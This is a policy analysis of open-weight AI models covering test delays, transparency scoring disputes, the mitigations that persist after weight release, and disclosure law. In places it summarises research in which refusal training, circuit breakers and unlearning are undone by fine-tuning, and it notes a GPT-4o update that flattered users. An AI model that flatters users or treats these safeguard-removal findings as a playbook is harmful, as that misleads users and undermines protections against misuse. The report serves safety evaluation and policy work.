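**Cost and skill.** Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so a university lab could run one on a single graphics chip or a small cluster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion, 40 times the top of that range. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take 2.8 terabytes of memory. People without that hardware can pay a company to run the model for them, but they usually get only its answers, much as with a closed model.

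Running a model on an existing test is fairly cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Designing and building the test is the expensive part because it requires security experts.

Biological harms are even harder to assess. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A detailed but wrong answer could score the same as one that would help someone make a weapon, and telling them apart requires specialists.

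**Delay.** Government testers have become faster, but most of their results still arrive after the weights:

| Model | Weights released | Outside results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | CAISI, 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI, 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | A month at most |
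| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI, 8 July 2026 | 22 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | AISI, 8 December 2026 | About a month |

Independent researchers may publish smaller tests sooner, but many people can download a popular model within a few weeks, and the developer can't recall their copies. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, whose larger version is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

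Late results still have some use. AISI measures the gap between open and closed models partly to tell companies how long they have to strengthen their defences before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

Outsiders can also test a model before its weights come out if the developer first offers it as a hosted service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two agencies could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. Moonshot had at most four days to act on these findings before the planned release. A longer gap between the hosted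 launch and the release of the weights would make such tests much more useful.

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and an attacker who tries harder than the testers may get more out of it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised.

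The number of test runs also affects whether testers see a model succeed. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are also harder, as TechInformed points out, so the average makes Kimi K3 look far from a successful attack. But it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who ran it only five times would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it succeed. The simulation has no defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so this result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

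Even the same test can give somewhat different results for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, which did not explain the change. The difference is small compared with the gap between either score and Mythos Preview's 57%, but it would matter if a developer or regulator had set a threshold at 22%.

When a developer publishes its test results, outsiders can compare their own results with them. Before relying on its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had published on one science test and one mathematics test, which helped to rule out mistakes in how it was running the model. It couldn't do the same for hacking or biology, because Z.ai had published no scores for them.

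## Is the scoring unfair to open models?

Some FMTI indicators fit open models poorly, but that explains few of the low scores that open-weight developers received for risks and mitigations. A developer that publishes no risk results rightly loses points. But a developer can also lose points for not disclosing information it never had, or on indicators about protecting weights that anyone can download. Critics of the first edition argued that these problems biased the whole index against open models. They were right about several indicators, and the 2025 revision fixed some of them.

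### The 2023 critique and BLOOMZ

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron, 2023) came out in October 2023, the same month as the index, and EleutherAI hosts a corrected version. The critique's main example was BLOOMZ, an openly released language model from a research collaboration called BigScience. The FMTI team had scored BLOOMZ as Hugging Face's flagship, although only 4 of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors worked there. The critics also thought the team had picked the wrong model, because BigScience had built an earlier one, BLOOM, specifically to show how to develop AI transparently.

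The FMTI team gave BLOOMZ 53 points out of 100. The critics rescored it at 85, or 87 in an earlier version of their critique. They disclose that they worked on BLOOMZ or belong to institutions that did, so they had a stake in the project they were scoring. They also report similar errors for other models but give a corrected total only for BLOOMZ, so we can't compare their 85 with the 54 the FMTI team gave Meta.

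Questions that don't apply to BLOOMZ explain only part of the 32-point difference. The critics count more than ten of them. If BLOOMZ lost ten points this way, leaving those questions out would give it 53 out of 90, or 59%. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether BigScience had already disclosed the information. For example, the FMTI team recorded that BigScience had not reported who owned the computers it used, but the critics point out that the BLOOMZ paper gives this information. They say the team also overlooked data documentation linked from the model card. Mistakes like these would lower the score of any developer that discloses such information in research papers, as open projects often do.

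The FMTI team doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply. The critique quotes two answers from correspondence. Lambert adds that Shayne Longpre, who co-authored the index, privately acknowledged flaws in the method, and says the team preferred to do something about transparency despite them.

### Is writing about harm a form of transparency?

The critics' most basic objection applies to every indicator on risks and mitigations. They argue that a developer does not become more transparent by writing fifty pages about the harm its model might do. They compare this to a gun maker handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but reveals nothing about the company.

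The comparison works for generic warnings. A pamphlet about injuries gives a buyer no information about the particular gun that a doctor couldn't provide. But suppose the gun maker had dropped 500 loaded pistols onto concrete and 12 had fired. Outsiders wouldn't know that unless the company told them, so publishing the result would clearly be transparency.

AI developers publish both test results and descriptions of risks. IBM's scores on the AttaQ safety test, whatever their faults, are evidence of how its model behaves. DeepSeek's web page on the risks of AI is mostly description, and it earned a point. A list of risks can still be informative if it records what the developer considered, since outsiders can't otherwise find that out. But a reader can't distinguish such a record from a list copied from elsewhere.

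Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* contains an intermediate case. AI21 Labs earned its risk evaluation point by linking to a public safety leaderboard run by Enkrypt AI, which AI21 had paid to test its models. The leaderboard contains test results, but a reader could have found them without AI21's link.

The stricter 2025 rules partly address the objection. But a developer can still earn three of the ten points on risks and mitigations with fairly generic text, by listing risks, listing mitigations, and mapping one to the other. Those three indicators account for 9 of the 18 points that open developers earned on these topics and 13 of the 27 that closed developers earned. Credit for generic text is therefore a real problem, but it affects both groups about equally.

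Leaving out all ten indicators would also barely change the comparison between open and closed developers. The open group's average would rise from 50% to about 52%, and the closed group's would stay at about 35%.

### Questions meant for hosted services

The critics also object that the FMTI team judged a downloadable model as if it were a hosted service. In 2023, a developer could earn points for disclosing how many people its model affected, what share of applications belonged to each market sector, and how users could appeal a ban. Nobody at Hugging Face or BigScience could have known the first two figures for BLOOMZ. Secretly monitoring the people who downloaded it would have betrayed their trust, and might not have been technically possible.

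The scorers also gave BLOOMZ no credit for its licence on the indicators about permitted users and behavior, even though the licence restricted certain uses. The critics count at least seven points that BLOOMZ wrongly lost in this way.

BLOOMZ also lost points on seven of the ten or so questions about user data. The FMTI team replied that it would award points to any developer that disclosed that it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

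That was a good argument in 2023, when the FMTI team scored documents that developers had written before they saw the questions. Since 2024, participating companies have received all 100 questions and had weeks to answer them, so the argument is much weaker for them. It still has some force for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because the team wrote their reports itself, although both companies had a chance to respond to their scores.

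Under the 2025 rule, developers can earn points on some of these questions by stating that they don't have the information. The scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's report on Meta show that a developer can earn the point for naming the top outside products that use its model by stating that it has no figures on them. It can earn the point for naming its largest business users in the same way. The team also dropped the questions about market sectors and appeals.

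Some questions about usage are still hard to apply to downloadable models. One indicator requires developers to disclose the number of monthly queries through each main distribution channel. For DeepSeek, the team found only the download count on Hugging Face, which did not qualify. DeepSeek cannot count queries to copies that other people run, though it could count those to its own app and API.

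The FMTI team avoided the worst mismatch by excluding nonprofit and academic developers, so the index would no longer score a project like BLOOMZ. The mismatch remains for anyone who wants to apply the same questions to a research release. But the five open developers in the 2025 index all run services as well as releasing weights, so most questions about services apply to them. Meta, for instance, reported that its Meta AI assistant had a billion monthly users across its apps, but lost the point because it did not give a figure for each app, which it could presumably have done.

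The critics also predicted that the index would favour large companies, which can hire people to write documentation for every question. The 2025 scores give this little support. AI21 Labs, with about 60 people on its model team, scored 66, while Meta scored 31. Preparing a report takes effort, but a fairly small company can do it.

### How much should weights and data be worth?

The critics think the two most important facts about a model's transparency are whether outsiders can get its weights and its training data. They calculated that these counted for 3 points out of 100 in 2023, one for weights and two for data.

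The FMTI team replied that releasing weights helped a developer earn six points, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics found that OpenAI had earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights, so only one point depended on the release. They had overlooked that point in their first version, and they say in EleutherAI's corrected version that they regret the error.

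The direct reward for openness is still small. In 2025, a developer could earn four points for it, one each for releasing open weights, giving outsiders access to the data, describing the data well enough to replicate it, and releasing training code.

Giving few points directly for releasing weights is defensible in an index of what companies tell the public, though it undervalues how much easier weights make it to check a developer's claims. But open release also helps developers earn points indirectly. AI21 Labs, DeepSeek and IBM each earned the point for describing their model's architecture in detail through a configuration file that people use to run the weights. Meta earned the point for free researcher access by explaining that researchers could download Llama.

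The critics' complaint about GPT-4 is also weaker now, because the revised rules separate secretive developers from open ones considerably better. The critics objected that OpenAI had earned half the points for methods and basic model information in 2023 while revealing nothing important about how it built the model. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI no points for model information and at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs.

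### The indicator on stolen weights

The clearest example of poor fit is the indicator on theft of the weights, since an open-weight developer wants people to copy them.

According to their reports, IBM and AI21 Labs both earned the point for disclosing safeguards against theft. Stanford CRFM's scorers accepted IBM's account of its pre-release access controls. AI21 Labs answered only that Jamba is an open-weight model available from Hugging Face. The scorers took this to mean that Jamba had no safeguards against theft, which was enough to earn the point.

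DeepSeek and Meta got no point, although their weights are public too. Meta did not answer the question. In DeepSeek's report, Stanford CRFM recorded that R1's weights were available under the permissive MIT licence, but gave DeepSeek a zero for providing no information about theft. Alibaba scored 0% on mitigations, so it did not get the point either.

The scorers inferred AI21's answer from its public weights, and they knew that the other three developers' weights were public too. This would weaken the argument that they shouldn't guess what a developer would have answered.

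This one indicator creates most of the gap between open and closed developers on mitigations. The table shows the effect of removing it, and of two other changes to the scores:

| Version of the mitigation scores | Open developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 8 of 25 points (32%) | 16 of 40 points (40%) |
| Without the theft indicator | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| With the theft point for all five open developers | 11 of 25 (44%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
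| Without the theft indicator or IBM's efficacy point | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |

Without the theft indicator, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 1, and the median developer in each group scores 25%. If DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had each received the point that AI21 Labs earned with one sentence, the open group would have scored higher.

The last row is there because some scoring decisions favoured open developers. IBM received the efficacy point without measuring what its mitigations achieve. AI21 Labs cited a paper with some related results but received no point because they were for Jamba 1.5, not its successor, Jamba 1.6. Removing IBM's point restores most of the gap. With so few companies, the mitigation scores can't show whether open or closed developers disclose more.

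The theft indicator has some use for open releases, because a leak before the planned release date could expose a version whose safety training is unfinished. IBM's answer covers the period before release and AI21's doesn't, but both earned the same point.

### Which other indicators fit an open release?

Apart from theft, the index has nine indicators on risks and mitigations and eleven related ones elsewhere. They can be sorted by whether a developer can give a useful answer about a model that other people run:

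| Fit | Indicators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fits an open release | Risk taxonomy; risk evaluation; reproducible risk evaluation; independent testers before release; contracted risk evaluators; mitigations mapped to risks; reproducible mitigation tests; risk thresholds; release stages; protections for outside developers; documentation on responsible use; misuse incident reporting | The developer can answer without seeing or controlling how people use their copies |
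| Fits only a service | Protections in the developer's own products; extra protections for business customers; enforcement of the acceptable use policy; enforcement statistics | The developer has to run a product or deal with its users directly |
| Needs rewording | Mitigation taxonomy; mitigation efficacy; security incident reporting; detection of machine-generated content | The subject matters for open releases, but the current rule misses part of it |

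Developers of open models can meet the misuse reporting indicator even though they can't watch what people do with downloaded copies, because it only requires a reporting policy. IBM has one that covers its openly released models.

The two indicators on enforcement are poorly suited to developers that use a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, because these developers have no acceptable use rules to enforce against people who download the model. They can still earn both indicators by stating that they do not enforce a policy.

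The mitigation taxonomy indicator needs rewording because it covers only post-training. Meta reported that it filters pretraining data as a first step in protecting children. That filtering affects the weights people download, but it doesn't count towards this indicator. The efficacy indicator compares the model before and after the developer's mitigations, so it doesn't show what happens when someone with the weights tries to undo those mitigations.

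The scoring notes give data breaches and attacks that overload a service as examples of security incidents. An open-weight developer also has to worry about someone distributing a doctored copy of its model under its name. The indicator on machine-generated content has a similar problem, because a company may mark the text or images its own service produces without building marking into the downloadable model.

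Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, an open-weight developer with many business customers could publish extra advice for them, which would make that indicator less specific to services. But most of the core risk indicators clearly belong in the first group.

### Which low scores does poor fit excuse?

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba can be excused for missing the points on theft because that part of the scoring doesn't suit open models. Open developers can also be excused for not knowing how many queries people send to downloaded copies or how often those people break the rules. They don't have that excuse for withholding the same information about their own services.

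It explains very little of the low scores on risks and mitigations. We can test this by keeping only the seven indicators in those two groups that fit an open release as they stand, which leaves out theft, the mitigation taxonomy and efficacy:

| Developer | All ten indicators | The seven that fit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 |

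On these seven, open developers average 34% and closed developers 25%. The open group does better here than in the published mitigation scores, but IBM earned half of the group's points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba together earned 2 of a possible 21 points.

DeepSeek could have published risk results when it released R1 and explained which risks its safety training was meant to reduce. It also earned none of the five points for protections outside the model. Two of those points, which cover protections for outside developers and documentation on responsible use, fit open releases well. A third, on protections in a developer's own products, also applies to DeepSeek because it runs an app.

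Alibaba could have earned at least one point by listing the risks it considered for Qwen 3, which requires no control over anyone's copy.

Meta has the weakest excuse for not disclosing its results, because it had already tested Llama 4 for severe risks. It could have published those results with the weights without knowing anything about who downloaded the model.

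## Which mitigations still work after the weights are released?

Developers have the most opportunity to make an open-weight model safer before anyone downloads it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can keep that knowledge out of the weights, and testing a deliberately modified copy can show how much harm the model could do if misused. After release, monitoring, account bans and service filters work only on the copies the developer hosts. Researchers haven't found a way to make downloaded weights tamper-proof.

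### Who controls each mitigation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts mitigations by function: limiting a model's abilities, shaping its behavior, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves. For an open-weight model, it is more useful to ask who can switch a mitigation off after release:

| Who controls it after release | Mitigations | Effect on a downloaded copy |
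|---|---|---|
| The developer, on its own service | Monitoring, account bans, identity checks, filters on prompts and answers | None |
| Anyone who can modify the weights | Refusal training, filtering of training data, removal of abilities after training, watermarks in the weights | Present at first, but removable with varying effort |
| Whoever runs the copy | Companion filter models, licence terms, advice on responsible use | Only if that person applies or obeys them |
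| The developer, but only until release | Staged release, tests of modified versions, the option of not releasing | Determines which copies exist at all |

Developers who release a model's weights lose the protections that are applied after deployment. The Frontier Model Forum says its members rely more on these protections than on limiting what a model knows, because they can implement and assess them more reliably.

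The released weights include the effects of refusal training, but people who download them can undo it. Refusal rates therefore mostly describe what ordinary users will encounter.

A developer can also take down the download page and offer a safer replacement. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that this can slow a model's spread and make the harmful version obsolete sooner, although it doesn't affect existing copies. UK AISI's researchers considered training data curation to be among the most important techniques they reviewed, along with audits in which testers have full access to the model and can modify it.

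### Filtering the training data

Filtering aims to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. The developer searches the training text for documents on that subject and removes them before training. A filtered model should leave an attacker much less to recover than a model trained to refuse, which still has the knowledge in its weights.

The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included EleutherAI and AISI. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested for this knowledge with harmless questions on related topics such as virology.

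Their filter flagged any document containing at least two words from a list of specialist terms. In the main stage of training, they removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. In the shorter final stage, they tried a second check, in which a small language model separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology. This cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect measure of what a model doesn't know, because the model can guess the answers. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

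On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably suffer.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the models, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. One of those defences, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it but had no effect on the filtered models. This is a practical advantage of filtering, because businesses often retrain open models on their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

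The study tested only about 17 hours of retraining on two high-end chips, and a determined group could do much more. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using dangerous information from a supplied document, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied documents together. Training models on false biology gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores.

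It is also unclear how well the results apply to the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and Casper and colleagues say that larger models might need stricter filtering of training data because they may learn more from each document. They also find that filtering has worked for knowledge of whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

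A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is nearly useless without the amount removed and the measured effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier model's filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found similar biology scores. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a lot from half of a large collection.

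### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. Moonshot AI noticed that K3.1 Pro got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, and traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

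Moonshot measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
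|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts had a small effect, removing 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. One likely reason is that they came late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with further training, so the cuts could not undo what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start.

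The released model, K3.1 Pro, is still very good at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that it completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, at about $42 per success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in two of ten, a difference too small to mean much. As in AISI's earlier tests, the network had no human defenders. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so AISI did not need to modify it or trick it into helping.

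Moonshot justifies the release by comparing its model with others. The company says it aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). AISI's results fit that claim, since Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in November.

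To assess misuse risk, it would be better to compare K3.1 Pro with models that people can already download than with closed models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and can block dangerous requests, so someone who can't get its help may be able to get similar help from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's own figures support its case when the comparison is with open models, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

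Moonshot's disclosure is still unusually informative. The company identifies the risk, explains where it removed data, and compares versions with and without the cuts. That comparison can't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability by training the released model on hacking data.

### Removing an ability after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove a dangerous ability from a finished one. Researchers call this *unlearning*. A related approach, *tamper-resistant training*, tries to make a model's safeguards harder to undo.

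Neither defence is mature enough to rely on. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attack these defences, even the best fail within several hundred steps of retraining. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. This is consistent with the AI Safety Index, which has recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards on any frontier open-weight release.

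In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) of the AI company Reflection looked for a method that would remove one ability from a model, survive tampering and leave related abilities intact. They used harmless abilities, such as recalling geography facts and programming in Perl, as substitutes for dangerous ones. They tested several methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none met all three requirements.

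In one experiment, two models refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" But when the researchers asked them to judge possible answers one at a time, they picked the right one about 91% of the time if it was among the options, compared with 96% for the original model. This is limited evidence that the models kept the knowledge, because a weaker model supplied the options, and that model's most common answer was right slightly more often overall.

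The Perl experiments gave clearer results. By editing a single layer of the model, Proud and Fram could reduce its Perl skill without much damage to its skill in two related languages, Python and Bash. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill in all five runs. Editing all 36 layers was hard to control. In eight of ten further runs, the model's Bash skill suffered too much before the researchers had removed enough of its Perl skill.

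One set of models still refused at least 89% of test requests after the kind of tampering the researchers had prepared them for, but quickly stopped refusing under a different kind.

Developers often train a model with 32-bit numbers and release it with 16-bit ones to save space, and this rounding can erase small edits to the weights. In one set of runs, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the 16-bit copy. A developer that tested only the 32-bit version could therefore report a safeguard that is partly missing from the released model.

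Proud and Fram conclude that applying unlearning to a finished model can't by itself justify an open release. Unlearning may still be useful alongside filtering if the developer reports how little effort it takes to reverse.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Because safeguards can fail, a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. Wallace and colleagues tried to determine this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They point out that developers of open models had usually estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which doesn't account for what people can do after modifying the model.

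The team imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking.

On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. If OpenAI had published only the released model's score, the model would have looked harmless.

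Most of the other results supported the release. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model did about as well as o3 on four more tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

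Extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Even after this training, the model scored below o3 on every test and never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. That finding was soon out of date, as open-weight models were completing some of AISI's simulated attacks unaided by the following summer.

OpenAI's decision also depended on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss. The modified version generally scored highest among the open models, usually by a small margin. The comparison made gpt-oss look somewhat riskier relative to the other models, because the team didn't give them the same malicious training.

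Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even if each new model adds only a little risk to the previous one, a series of such releases can still reach a dangerous level. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Moonshot's principle of staying behind the best closed models has the same problem, because those models keep improving.

The tests may have underestimated the worst case. The team had fairly little specialist training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not add back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, although they say its abilities were similar to the released version's.

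UK AISI considers this kind of testing crucial for open-weight releases, but the methods are still immature. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedure and no toolkit that covers the full range of modifications, so two developers could both report a "worst-case test" and mean very different things.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a small group or through a hosted service, and publishes the weights later. Before then, it can watch how people use the model, fix problems, and change its plans. It can also let early users fine-tune the model on its servers, which would show how people try to modify it.

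How much this helps depends on how long the early stage lasts and whether the developer acts on what it learns. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a discouraging example. The company released the weights as promised, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, even though UK AISI and CAISI had just found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

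Moonshot used a similar schedule for K3.1 Pro. It launched the hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. That left outsiders at most 12 days to test the model before the weights were due, far less time than AISI took to publish its hacking results.

People who plan to misuse a model also have a good reason to wait until they can download it and use it unmonitored. A trial period with little observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release. Outside tests during that period are more informative, especially if the testers can modify the model.

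Researchers are also studying ways to release only part of a model. A developer could keep some of the layers on a private server, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to release the model in encrypted form, but Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

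### Licences and companion filters

A licence gives a developer legal grounds to act against misuse, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. It is most likely to influence companies with a reputation and assets to protect, while criminals can ignore it.

To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the misuse, show that the model involved is its own, and identify the person responsible. Watermarks in the weights could help with the second step, but common modifications can make current ones undetectable. DeepLearning.AI describes Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 as restrictive. Readers could better judge its value as a mitigation if Moonshot also reported how it looks for violations and what it has done about them.

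Licences can make a model less safe if they discourage testing. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some use legal terms that hinder this research.

IBM (Granite Guardian), Meta (Llama Guard 4), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and Nvidia (NemoGuard) offer companion filters. These filters do not protect against a determined attacker, who can leave them out.

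Filters are still useful to people who want them. A hospital that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model has good reason to leave the filter on. UK AISI says such tools can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misuse, and give other developers safeguards to build into their products. The hospital would need to know how often the filter misses harmful answers, how often it blocks legitimate medical questions, and which languages it works in.

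### What developers disclose about these measures

Casper and colleagues surveyed what open-weight developers report about safeguards. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a foundation model in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model. The list included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM and OpenAI, but not Meta.

| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it (of 10) |
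|---|---|
| Curating data for safety | 6 |
| Testing modified versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Watermarks or other ways to trace copies | 0 |

The figure of six for data curation counts even brief mentions. Only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section on it. Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences each, while gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a paragraph each. Some of these passages described safety training at later stages, which may be less resistant to tampering than filtering the original data.

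Casper and colleagues also looked at several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes and found that the developers of only two mentioned curating data for safety.

The survey measures whether developers mentioned a safeguard, so it doesn't show which safeguards they used or how well those worked. It also covers only technical reports and model cards. It records no mention of data curation for DeepSeek-R1, for example, although DeepSeek has described its data filter elsewhere. The survey dates from October 2025, a year before Moonshot published its results for K3.1 Pro.

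In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had publicly described efforts to filter their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

An informative disclosure would start by naming the risk that a measure addresses. The other details depend on the measure:

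| Measure | What the developer did | Measured effect | Evidence about modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, bans and service filters | Which services they cover and what they look for | Violations found and dangerous requests blocked | A clear statement that downloads lack these protections |
| Refusal training | The kinds of request it covers | Refusals before and after training, including of harmless requests | Scores on dangerous tasks after someone removes the refusals |
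| Data filtering | The stage of training, the selection method and the share of documents removed | Comparison with a similar model trained on unfiltered data | How much retraining restores the knowledge, and what the model can do with supplied documents |
| Unlearning or tamper-resistant training | The targeted ability and the related abilities it should preserve | Changes in both, measured on the exact files released | Results for several kinds of modification, with the effort each required |
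| Staged release | Who had access, and for how long | Problems found and changes made before release | Whether early testers could modify the model |
| Licence | Forbidden uses and protections for safety researchers | Violations found and action taken | Whether the terms cover modified copies |
| Companion filter | The harms and languages it covers | Harmful content missed and harmless content blocked | Whether it still catches harmful answers from a modified model |

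Developers can publish most of this without helping attackers. OpenAI described its tests of gpt-oss in general terms and kept the modified weights private. That makes the tests harder to repeat, but it is a reasonable compromise when full instructions could be dangerous. Details of a filter seem less sensitive, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code along with their models.

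## What does the law require open-weight developers to disclose about risk?

Very few laws require open-weight developers to publish enough detail for outsiders to judge their mitigations. The most relevant rules come from the European Union and three American states. They mainly apply to the largest models, and in the EU most of the information goes to a regulator. A developer whose model falls below the size thresholds may have no legal duty to tell anyone about the model's risks.

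| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the main risk duties | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | No risk results under the Act itself; summaries in some cases under a voluntary code |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
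| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |

### The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the European market its *provider*. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties:

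- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) on request
- give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The provider of a free and open-source model is exempt from the first two requirements. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that such a provider, if based outside the EU, doesn't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
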